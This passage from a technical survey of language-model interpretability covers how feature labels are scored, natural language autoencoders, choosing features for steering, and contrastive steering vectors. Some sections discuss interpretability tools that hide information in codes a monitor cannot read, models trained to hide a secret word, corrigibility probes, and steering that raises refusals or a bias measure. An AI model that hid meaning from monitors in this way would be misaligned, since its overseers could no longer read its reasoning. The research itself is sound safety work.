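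A second model then tests the label. In simulation, the oldest test, the model is given the label and a text and predicts the feature's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, the model predicts only which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens. Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. If a feature is active on "bank" only in texts about rivers, the label "the word bank" will score well on fuzzing but worse on detection.

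With Llama as the tester, detection costs $588 per 100,000 features and fuzzing $676, while simulation costs between $3,600 and $18,700. The cheaper tests are not obviously worse. When people rated 81 labels by hand, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Even the cheaper tests cost far more than labelling, which Paulo and colleagues put at $200 per million features, or $20 per 100,000.

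Here is how a detection score works. Suppose a feature is active on texts about suspension bridges and the explainer has labelled it "bridges". The tester gets five texts that activate the feature and five random ones that don't. It says yes to four of the first five, missing one that describes cables and towers without using the word "bridge", and no to all the random ones. Precision is the share of its yeses that are right, recall is the share of activating texts it found, and the F1 score combines them:

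precision = 4/4 = 1, recall = 4/5 = 0.8, F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.89

Now replace two of the random texts with texts about railway bridges, which do not activate the feature. The tester says yes to both:

precision = 4/6 = 0.67, recall = 0.8, F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.8 / (0.67 + 0.8) = 0.73

The share of correct answers falls from 90% to 70%, although the label is the same in both cases. A score therefore means little unless one knows how the tester's non-activating texts were chosen. SAEBench, a common set of tests for SAEs, reports the simpler score, the share of correct answers, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025).

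A balanced test also doesn't reflect how rarely most features activate. Paulo and colleagues put the share of texts that activate a feature at under 0.01%. A tester that wrongly marks 1% of non-activating texts as activating would look excellent on ten examples, but in a million texts it would produce about 10,000 false alarms alongside fewer than 100 real activations.

### Labels that describe the output

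A researcher who wants to steer a model needs to know how a feature affects the output, and the texts that activate the feature may not show this. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition but promotes words about war. Together, the inputs and promoted words suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern.

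Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways to label a feature from its effects. The first, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction by the model's final matrix and keeps the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. This takes one multiplication and no texts. The second, TokenChange, runs 32 short random prompts with and without the feature fixed at a high value, then lists the tokens whose scores changed most. An explainer model turns either list into a label.

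The researchers tested the labels in two ways. For the input test, a model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. For the output test, they steered the model with the feature and, separately, with two random features, adjusting the strengths so that each changed the model's next-token probabilities by a similar amount. A judge model then saw the label and three sets of 12 steered texts, and had to pick the set that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

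| Source of the label | Gemma-2 2B, SAE features: input / output | Llama 3.1 8B, SAE features: input / output | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons: input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6 / 49.2 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three labels joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

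(Percentage of labels that passed. The SAE features are from the residual stream. A label fails the input test if neither set of sentences activates the feature, so scores can fall below 50%.)

On Gemma-2, labels made from outputs did better on the output test, and combining all three labels added another ten points. The gap between the input and output tests was clearest for neurons, where labels from activating texts passed the input test 86% of the time but barely beat guessing on the output test. Weak steering probably explains some of this, since a single neuron changes the residual stream only a little and no kind of label did well. On Llama's SAE features, however, labels from activating texts matched TokenChange and beat VocabProj. The paper's general claim that output-based labels do better on the output test is therefore too strong, and the safer conclusion is that combining the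 sources helps. The output test is also lenient, because a vague label can easily fit the right texts better than those from two random features.

VocabProj and TokenChange can also describe features with no known activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma-2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead and built prompts from their output labels and tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLP layers. A start-of-text marker and one token were enough to activate most of these features, which shows that they can be active but gives little evidence of when they would be in ordinary text.

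Paulo and colleagues also scored some labels by how well they matched text generated under steering, and found that these scores had a slight negative correlation with scores from fuzzing, an input test. A low score on an input test is therefore a poor reason to reject a feature for steering.

### An agent that revises its labels

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) label features through repeated experiments instead of in a single attempt. One part of their system, InterpAgent, starts from a candidate label and writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the model and scores the label on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing, a judge model's rating, and two statistics on how far apart the two groups' activations are. The agent then uses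 the label's weakest scores to propose alternatives. Poor detection, for example, suggests that the label is too broad. The process ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the best label stops changing. If quite different labels are still about equally good, the agent reports that the feature has several meanings.

One feature's first label was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The revised labels all added that the texts were in informal French. For another feature, the agent reported two labels, "coding snippets and equations" and one about medical research, because they stayed close in the ranking.

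The other part of the system looks for features to label. It starts with a set of prompts sorted into groups, such as Spanish and other languages. The program lists every feature's activation on each prompt, compresses these lists to a few dimensions, and links each prompt to its nearest neighbours. Clusters in the resulting graph show whether the activations separate the groups. Because the graph connects only prompts, the program needs a further step to pick features. A statistical test compares each feature's activations inside and outside a group, with a correction for testing thousands of features at once. The program drops features whose difference is small, and a judge model then rejects most of the rest, keeping between 0.2% and 4% of candidates. The surviving features for five language families, code, mathematics and harmful content were all more active on matching prompts than on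 random ones. This is a weak check, because the search had selected them for a similar difference.

A revised label beat the original for 83% of features when Claude 4 Sonnet did the revising, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But each original label competed with up to four revised ones, and if all five were equally good, a revised label would win 80% of the time by chance. The Gemini result is about what chance would produce, and the Claude result is only slightly higher (50 of 60 features, where chance would give 48). With GPT-4o mini, the original label won more often than chance would predict. The examples show that revision can repair a bad label, but these win rates do not show that it improves labels in general. A better test would compare the original with only the final revision, on new texts.

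All seven measures concern inputs. The system can also test a label by steering with the feature, but by default this does not affect the ranking. A label could therefore improve on every measure and still poorly predict the effects of steering.

### Natural language autoencoders

A feature label has to cover every text in which the feature is active. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a tool that describes a single activation, at one token of one text, without any dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The activation verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and the activation reconstructor predicts the original activation from those paragraphs alone. The pair is built like an SAE, with English text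 in place of the list of feature activations.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token, and the program puts the activation where that token's vector would normally go. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and a learned linear map turns its state at the last token into a predicted activation. For an activation h, scaled to length 1, and a description z, training lowers

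loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's prediction. The reconstructor can learn this by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because it samples words, and one cannot compute how a small change in its weights would change a sampled word. It writes several descriptions of the same activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller error. Suppose h = (0.6, 0.8). If one description leads to (0.5, 0.8), the squared error is 0.01, and if another leads to (0.9, 0.4), it is 0.25. Training makes the first kind of description more likely and the second less likely.

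This objective doesn't require readable English. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as their reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a penalty during reinforcement learning keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned from the summaries.

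The usual measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a pair that always predicts the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The summaries alone raise it to 0.3–0.4, and full training raises it to 0.6–0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Using the pair also takes a lot of compute, because it generates about 500 tokens for every activation.

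kitft's *NLA Models*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains the released pairs. Each pair covers one layer of an open-weight model: layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B, 41 of Gemma 3 27B, 32 of Gemma 3 12B and 20 of Qwen2.5 7B. The model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* reports a variance explained of 0.752 for the Qwen2.5 pair, measured on its training data. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* covers layer 42 of a newer model, with a variance explained of about 0.78. Neuronpedia (2026) hosts the Llama pair and the larger Gemma pair, where users can try them without a graphics processor.

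A pair also works to some extent on fine-tuned versions of its model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a pair explains only slightly less variance after light fine-tuning of the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to twelve models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalizers' descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

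It is less clear whether these descriptions help label SAE features. In the post *How a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, labels written from the descriptions scored about the same as labels written from activating texts, and both were close to chance on three benchmarks. Poor labels or poor benchmarks could explain these scores.

### Good reconstruction and true descriptions

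*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that variance explained, which is used to validate released pairs, is also the quantity that training improves. A high value means the text contains enough information for one particular reconstructor to rebuild most of the activation. The sentences may still be false, because the reconstructor can learn to produce the right vector from wrong words. For example, if the verbalizer named the same king in every description of Korean history, the reconstructor could learn to map that name to "Korean history".

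*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that this happens in an artificial setting where the truth is known. Pairs trained together consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. For the Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording or order, but weaker evidence against one made of false statements, because those survive paraphrase and translation.

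They also deleted claims one at a time. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to identify which individual claims were false. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

Another worry is that a verbalizer merely recovers the nearby text and comments on it, as any reader could. The secret-word experiment is evidence against this, because the verbalizer produced different answers for the same text when models with different secrets processed it.

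Editing a description gives more direct evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. When they added it strongly enough, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though the edit worked only about half the time. The rabbit in the description was therefore connected to something the model used. But the description also quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

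Better reconstruction does not always make the descriptions more useful either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained pairs on Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. All the scores rose during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at indicating when a book was written and at naming a plausible method behind a maths answer. The researchers suggest that details that help reconstruction had displaced details that help a reader. Someone training a pair should therefore use tests like these, as well as the variance explained, to decide when to stop.

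### Failures to check for

Many labels are too broad. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined labels that people had given to 722 SAE features and found that 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. Ordinary detection scoring does not reveal this overlap because it tests each feature separately. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore takes some of its non-activating texts from texts that activate a similar feature. It also has two models test each other's labels rather than their own. For a first pass that takes less compute, a judge model can reject vague labels such as "things" or "terms", using grading instructions like those in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026).

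Other labels fit only the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the top examples were specific and good at ruling out non-activating texts, but missed many weaker activations. Sampling examples from the whole range helped, but sometimes made the labels too broad. However the examples are chosen, the test should cover the full range. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts texts into bands by activation strength, including a band for inactive texts, and scores a label by how well a model can use it to predict each text's band.

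A feature's rare second meaning is easy to miss because it may not appear in the sample. If it accounts for 5% of the feature's activating texts, a random sample of 40 will contain no example of it 13% of the time, and a sample of five will contain none 77% of the time. If the second meaning also activates the feature only weakly, the top examples will never include it. The best place to look for it is among the activating texts that the tester wrongly rejected, since those with something in common may be examples of the second meaning.

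Invented detail is mainly a problem with natural language autoencoders. A user can check names and quotations against the original text, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than specific ones, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of the method, Anthropic advises readers to look for themes and confirm them by other means, as it does when auditing its own models.

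Training can reduce the number of false claims a verbalizer makes. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 final steps in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and accuracy improved substantially. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. A low rate of false claims may therefore mean only that a verbalizer's descriptions are vague, so a comparison between verbalizers should also count the specific, true claims each one makes.

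## Finding the feature for a chosen behaviour

A user who wants to steer a model usually starts with a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or replying in Portuguese, and has to find a matching feature among tens of thousands or more. The user can search the feature labels, compare activations on texts with and without the behaviour, or correlate activations with correct answers. All three methods rely mainly on when a feature is active, so they can select one that is active when the behaviour occurs but does not cause it. A fourth method is to test how each candidate feature affects the output.

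### Labels and contrastive examples

Searching feature labels takes seconds and requires no data. A search by meaning, like the one in *Quickstart*, a guide to Goodfire's former hosted service, can match "jokes" to a feature labelled "humour". The result depends on the quality of the labels, most of which describe the texts that activate a feature. Many features share a label, so a search usually gives a shortlist.

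To rank features on contrastive examples, the user runs two sets of texts through the model and sorts the features by how much more active they are on the first set. This method doesn't need labels, but the ranking depends heavily on the choice of texts. If the first set is in Portuguese and the second in English, a feature for Romance languages or accented letters may rank as high as one for Portuguese. Adding Spanish texts to the second set moves the Romance-language and accented-letter features down the list.

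Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, ranked features on a large scale, using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts by topic. They calculated the share of a post's tokens on which a feature was active, and counted the feature as predicting a tag if that share passed a threshold. They then scored each pair of feature and tag with a variant of F1:

score = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

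TP is the number of tagged posts the feature flags, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of untagged posts it flags. In ordinary F1 the weight w is 1. Here it depends on how common the tag is, and for a tag on 1% of posts it is about 10. This weighting favours narrow, reliable features over broad ones. Suppose 100 posts have the tag and w is 10. A feature that flags 60 of them and 5 untagged posts scores 120 / (120 + 50 + 40) = 0.57. One that flags 90 of them and 40 untagged posts scores only 180 / (180 + 400 + 10) = 0.31, although its ordinary F1 would be slightly higher than the first feature's.

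On several forums, the features chosen this way steered Gemma-2-9B-IT about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, had in the comparison by Wu and colleagues. Prompting still worked better. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best-matched pairs of feature and tag, and set the steering strength separately for each pair. Someone who needs a particular behaviour can't switch to one that the dictionary represents better, so they will probably get weaker results.

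### Correlation with correct answers

Some behaviours are easier to score than to illustrate with matched texts. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, have the model answer a set of questions, mark each answer right (1) or wrong (0), and correlate these marks, y, with each feature's activation, z:

r = Cov(z, y) / √(Var(z) × Var(y))

The method uses activations only from the tokens the model generates, not from the prompt, because steering has to change what the model writes. If an answer has several tokens, z is the feature's highest activation among them. Suppose a feature's activations on four answers are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and only the first two answers are right. The correlation r between activation and correctness is then 0.95, which makes the feature a strong candidate. Its steering strength is its average activation on the right answers, here 3.5.

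The simplest version of CorrSteer steers with the single best feature in the model. CorrSteer-A uses the best feature from every layer at once, and CorrSteer-P keeps only those that improve results on validation questions. This step is useful because a feature can correlate with right answers without causing them. For example, a feature for basic geography might be active on right answers because geography questions are easy, and strengthening it would not help with other questions.

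CorrSteer-A raised Gemma-2 2B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, from 52.2% to 55.5%. Fine-tuning raised it to 55.8%, but 41% of its changes made the answer worse, compared with 21% for CorrSteer-A. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, CorrSteer-A lowered average accuracy from 54.4% to 40.3%, with very large differences between runs. Cho and colleagues suggest that each step of a solution needs different steering, whereas their method adds the same vector throughout.

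Much of the MMLU gain may come from the format of the answers. In one run, steering raised the model's score from 52.2% to 56.3%, but restricting its answers to the letters A to D raised it to 55.4% without steering. Cho and colleagues argue that format is not the main cause, because 89% of the average gain remained after they removed the features whose labels concerned punctuation and formatting. But such labels mostly describe the inputs that activate a feature, so a feature labelled "chemistry" could still make the model more likely to reply with a single letter.

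Their control experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Steering with randomly chosen features reduced accuracy to 6.3%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steered model had probably stopped giving usable answers. This shows how much damage badly chosen features can do, but a control that left the model able to answer would be a fairer comparison.

CorrSteer-A raised the share of harmful requests refused in the HarmBench test from 46.6% to 73.8%. In a separate run at the same strength, refusals of harmful requests rose from 46.4% to 60.4%, and refusals of safe ones rose from 2.4% to 21.9%. With only 108 examples, the difference between the two HarmBench results is unsurprising. Cho and colleagues say the method needs at least 100 scored answers and recommend about 4,000 for stable results, which takes around nine minutes on one consumer graphics processor.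 The method finds features for whatever behaviour is scored highly, and they also used it to raise a measure of gender bias from 0.177 to 0.922.

### Input scores and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature one score for how closely it follows the input and another for how strongly it affects the output. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature most promotes, found with the same calculation as VocabProj.

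For the input score, they collect up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and take the most active token in each:

input score = share of these tokens that are among the 20 promoted tokens

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral phrase "In my experience," with and without the feature strongly amplified. They look at whichever of the 20 promoted tokens comes out highest. If p is its probability, k its rank and V the size of the vocabulary, then

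P = (1 − k/V) × p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

Vocabularies are so large that the bracket is close to 1 for any highly ranked token. The score is therefore roughly the probability that steering adds to the best of the promoted tokens. Computing it takes about one run of the model per feature.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 is active on the word "primary" and also promotes it. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With this feature amplified at a moderate strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

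The difference between these layers is typical. In random samples of 100 features per layer, high input scores were common in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third. Few features scored high on both. Those that did often made the model write a word that goes with the promoted one, such as "lenses" for a feature that promotes "contact".

Arad and colleagues report that filtering out features with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold. That figure compares their filtered results with the scores that Wu and colleagues had published for SAE features. Their own rerun of the benchmark, which rates steered answers from 0 to 2, gives a smaller effect:

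| Method on Gemma-2-9B-IT | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, published by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The stricter filter raised the score to 1.9 times its unfiltered value at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31. The rest of the reported gain was present before any filtering, and Arad and colleagues suggest that different test instructions or an inconsistent judge model may explain it. The filtered averages also exclude every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the averages for LoRA and prompting include all the concepts.

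Jørgensen and Hansen used the output score in their selection and found it improved steering only modestly. They had already matched features to labelled texts, so there may have been fewer poor choices left to remove. The output score is therefore most useful for checking a shortlist made from labels alone.

### Auto Steer

Goodfire sold an early automated version of this search, called Auto Steer. It built the tool because the right features, and the right strength for each, were hard to find in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B. The user typed a request such as "be funny". According to Goodfire's documentation page for *Auto Steer*, the software then wrote examples with and without the behaviour, found the features that best distinguished them, worked out a new value for each feature, and returned these values as a set of edits.

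Users could combine these edits with hand-picked features, or apply them only under certain conditions. In one of Goodfire's examples, the model became funny only when features for talking like a pirate were active.

Because Auto Steer picked features by comparing contrasting examples, it could pick ones that responded to humour without producing it, and Goodfire advised users to test the edits. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a post, reports a week-long comparison of Auto Steer with a simple alternative, in which Llama 3.3 70B chose three features from the ten best matches in a label search. On the 70B model, the alternative generally produced more of the requested behaviour and more coherent text. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues later found in *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) that Auto Steer changed behaviour but greatly reduced accuracy. Goodfire has deprecated the interface and API, according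 to a February 2026 note on its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*.

### Agents that search for themselves

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent started from a feature and looked for a label. SAEScientist-Bench, released by Tan and colleagues in September 2026, tests agents on the reverse task, finding a feature for a given concept. Its 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, including six languages, cats, tax filing, job advertisements and clinical symptoms. In each task, the agent searches one dictionary of 131,072 features for layer 9 or layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT.

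The agent could send up to 64 texts at a time and request either the most active features or the activations of particular features. It could do this any number of times within an hour, then had to submit one feature. It could not steer the model. Ten agents did every task three times, for a total of 600 investigations.

The researchers then tested each submitted feature on 20 texts the agent had not seen: eight that expressed the concept, eight lookalikes and four unrelated ones. They compared it with an expert feature, taken from Neuronpedia's public examples or chosen by the researchers, and calculated three scores:

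rank score = 100 × 2r_expert / (r + r_expert)

selectivity score = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

steering score = 100 × max(0, (T − max(T_unsteered, T_random)) / 4)

In the first formula, r is the feature's average position when all the features are sorted by their activation on the concept texts. A feature with the same rank as the expert one scores 100. AUROC is the chance that a random concept text activates the feature more than a random lookalike or unrelated text, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a useless feature and 1 for a perfect one. T is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the steered answers to 20 prompts express the concept. The formula subtracts the rating for unsteered answers or for answers steered with a random direction of the same size, whichever is higher.

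| Agent | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 65.04 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 | 62.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 | 59.57 |
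| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 | 54.34 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 | 52.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

The order of the top three means little, because their averages are within a point of each other and two of them varied by about two points between runs. The gap between the selectivity and steering columns is much clearer. The best agents came close to the experts on selectivity, but none scored much more than half as high as the experts on steering.

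### The Portuguese task

GPT-5.6 Sol began the Portuguese task with eight passages on different topics and asked for the 80 most active features on each. The feature it eventually submitted, number 49607, was on none of these lists. Sol found it after extending the lists to 500 features and adding translations and texts about the language. It then compared candidates on six texts designed to separate Portuguese from things that resemble it:

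| Text | Feature 49607 (Sol's choice) | Feature 68458 | Feature 41424 (expert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings | 7.04 | 33.83 | 20.96 |
| Portuguese restaurant booking | 6.62 | 0.00 | 26.81 |
| English text about Portuguese | 0.00 | 3.38 | 33.67 |
| Spanish translation of the passage | 0.00 | 7.02 | 0.00 |
| Galician translation of the passage | 4.19 | 28.92 | 8.62 |
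| List of Portuguese words | 5.04 | 0.00 | 23.08 |

Feature 68458 had the highest activation on the first passage but did not activate on the restaurant booking. The expert feature was active on all the Portuguese texts, but it was more active on the English text about Portuguese. Sol's candidate was weaker than either, but it was active on both Portuguese passages and stayed at zero on English and Spanish. In a final test, Sol expanded "Obrigado" ("thank you") step by step into a long sentence, and the activation rose from 1.01 to 8.48. A new list of Portuguese words reached only 2.58. The feature seemed to respond more to connected Portuguese than to isolated words, and Sol submitted it.

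Sol's feature separated Portuguese from everything else perfectly on the evaluation texts. Its average position in the dictionary was 643, compared with 13 for the expert feature, so its rank score was 100 × 26 / (643 + 13) = 4. But it scored 89 for steering, slightly more than the expert feature's 85. When the prompt asked for a four-line poem, the model wrote four lines with Sol's feature and six with the expert one. The low rank score pulled the average of the three scores for Sol's feature down to 64, against 95 for the expert feature. For someone who wants to steer, the steering score is a better guide than the average.

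Kimi K3 found the expert feature after four rounds of texts. It first rejected one candidate that was active on English and Spanish and another that was active on Catalan. In the same run of the task, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna submitted feature 68458, which scored zero for steering.

### Misread measurements

Several agents designed a good test and then misread the result. To find a feature for Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 wrote a passage about a trip to the bakery and translated it into Spanish and English. The feature it submitted activated more strongly on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), and scored zero for steering. For clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 submitted a feature with an activation of 70.25 on a patient history that contained no symptoms, and dismissed this activation as negligible in its report. When the researchers steered the model with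 this feature and asked it to introduce itself, it replied with the medical history of a 32-year-old man.

Opus 5 did better with cats. One candidate feature was active on sentences about cats, but it was also active when Opus 5 tried it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". Opus 5 concluded that this feature detected the letters "cat" and chose the expert feature instead.

Testing more candidates did not reliably help. Opus 5 tested an average of 80 features per task and Kimi K3 tested 32, but their overall scores were almost the same. In 27 of its 60 investigations, Opus 5 measured the expert feature and then chose a different one. Sonnet 5 measured the expert feature less often. In 21 investigations, Sonnet 5 never tested the feature, although its search results included it.

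### Detecting and producing

Misreading explains some of the agents' bad choices, but their steering scores were also low because they could measure only activations and had to choose a feature without testing its effect on the model. The benchmark does not measure how well they would do if they could steer the model with their candidates before choosing.

The comparison with experts favours the expert features on selectivity, because Tan and colleagues used the evaluation texts when they chose and checked most of those features. They also based the range of steering strengths for the agents' features on the strength they had set for the expert feature, so the range may have been unsuitable for some of the agents' features.

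In at least one task, the expert feature was the worse choice for steering. For property listings at layer 20, it separated the texts perfectly but had a steering effect of 39. A feature that Sol and Grok 4.6 chose had a lower AUROC, 0.917, but a steering effect of 90, though it made 32.5% of outputs repetitive or incoherent. The feature that Kimi K3 chose had a steering effect of 94 but made 52.5% of outputs repetitive or incoherent.

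A feature that detects a concept well does not necessarily produce it, so a user should test both. The user can shortlist features using labels or contrastive examples, then use lookalike texts to remove candidates that respond to the wrong thing. The output score can then narrow the list quickly, but it measures only whether one promoted token becomes more likely. To make the final choice, the user should compare full steered answers to ordinary prompts with unsteered answers and with answers steered by a random direction of the same size. If the feature is only for monitoring, the detection test is enough.

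## Computing a steering direction from examples

A researcher who already knows which behaviour to change can compute a steering direction without a dictionary. They collect examples with and without the behaviour, record the model's activations on both sets, and subtract one average from the other. Contrastive activation addition uses this method, as does the work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. The method's weakness is that the subtraction keeps every consistent difference between the two sets of examples, including ones the researcher never noticed.

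### The difference in means

Suppose there are N pairs of texts, with activation pᵢ for the text that shows the behaviour and nᵢ for its partner. A natural choice of steering vector is the v that, when added to each nᵢ, brings it as close as possible to pᵢ. In squared distance, that means minimising

Σ ‖nᵢ + v − pᵢ‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

v = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − nᵢ) = average of p − average of n

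*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) points out that when all pairs have equal weight, the average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the averages of the two sets. The difference between averages also works when the sets are not paired.

Take polite and curt replies to two questions, with activations of two numbers each:

| Question | Polite reply | Curt reply | Difference |
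|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 4) | (2, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Average | (3.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | (2, 1) |

The steering direction is (2, 1). The subtraction cancels whatever the two replies to a question have in common, such as their subject, and averaging over many pairs shrinks random differences.

Suppose the second number increases with the length of the reply, and the polite reply to question 2 is longer than the curt one. Steering with (2, 1) will then make replies longer as well as more polite. If the researcher shortens that polite reply to the length of the curt one, its activation becomes (3, 2) and the direction becomes (2, 0).

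*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses the difference in means, describing it as simpler and well supported. The paper also describes two common alternatives. One takes the first principal component of the pair differences, and the other uses probes to choose which attention heads to steer.

### Choosing the examples

Panickssery and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differ by a single token. One of their corrigibility questions asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One copy of the question ends with the letter for consent and the other with the letter for refusal, and the software records the activation at that letter. If "A" always meant consent, the direction would partly be the difference between "A" and "B", so researchers randomise which letter means consent.

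Plotting the activations is a quick way to check the examples. If the activations never separate by behaviour, the examples are unlikely to give a useful direction. In the Llama 2 chat models, the activations always separated by letter, but they separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested steering on 40 datasets and two chat models in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). Even with balanced answers in the training examples, steering often worked much better when the desired answer was "Yes" rather than "No", or had one letter rather than the other. In several datasets, it moved the model away from the desired answer on almost half of the questions.

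Using more examples makes a steering vector more consistent, up to a point. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. On Llama 2 7B Chat, vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, while vectors from different samples of 200 to 500 had a similarity above 0.99. Adding examples reduces random noise but doesn't remove a confound that all the examples share.

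The same researchers tried seven prompt formats, and the resulting vectors had pairwise similarities as low as 0.07. The vectors still worked about equally well on average, so quite different directions can promote the same behaviour. With every format, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions.

A researcher also has to choose which activations to subtract. Subtracting activations on curt text from those on polite text contrasts politeness with its opposite. This may give a different direction from subtracting activations on neutral text, which contrasts politeness with its absence. If no matched negative examples exist, a common substitute is the average activation over the whole dataset, according to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025).

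### Choosing the token and the layer

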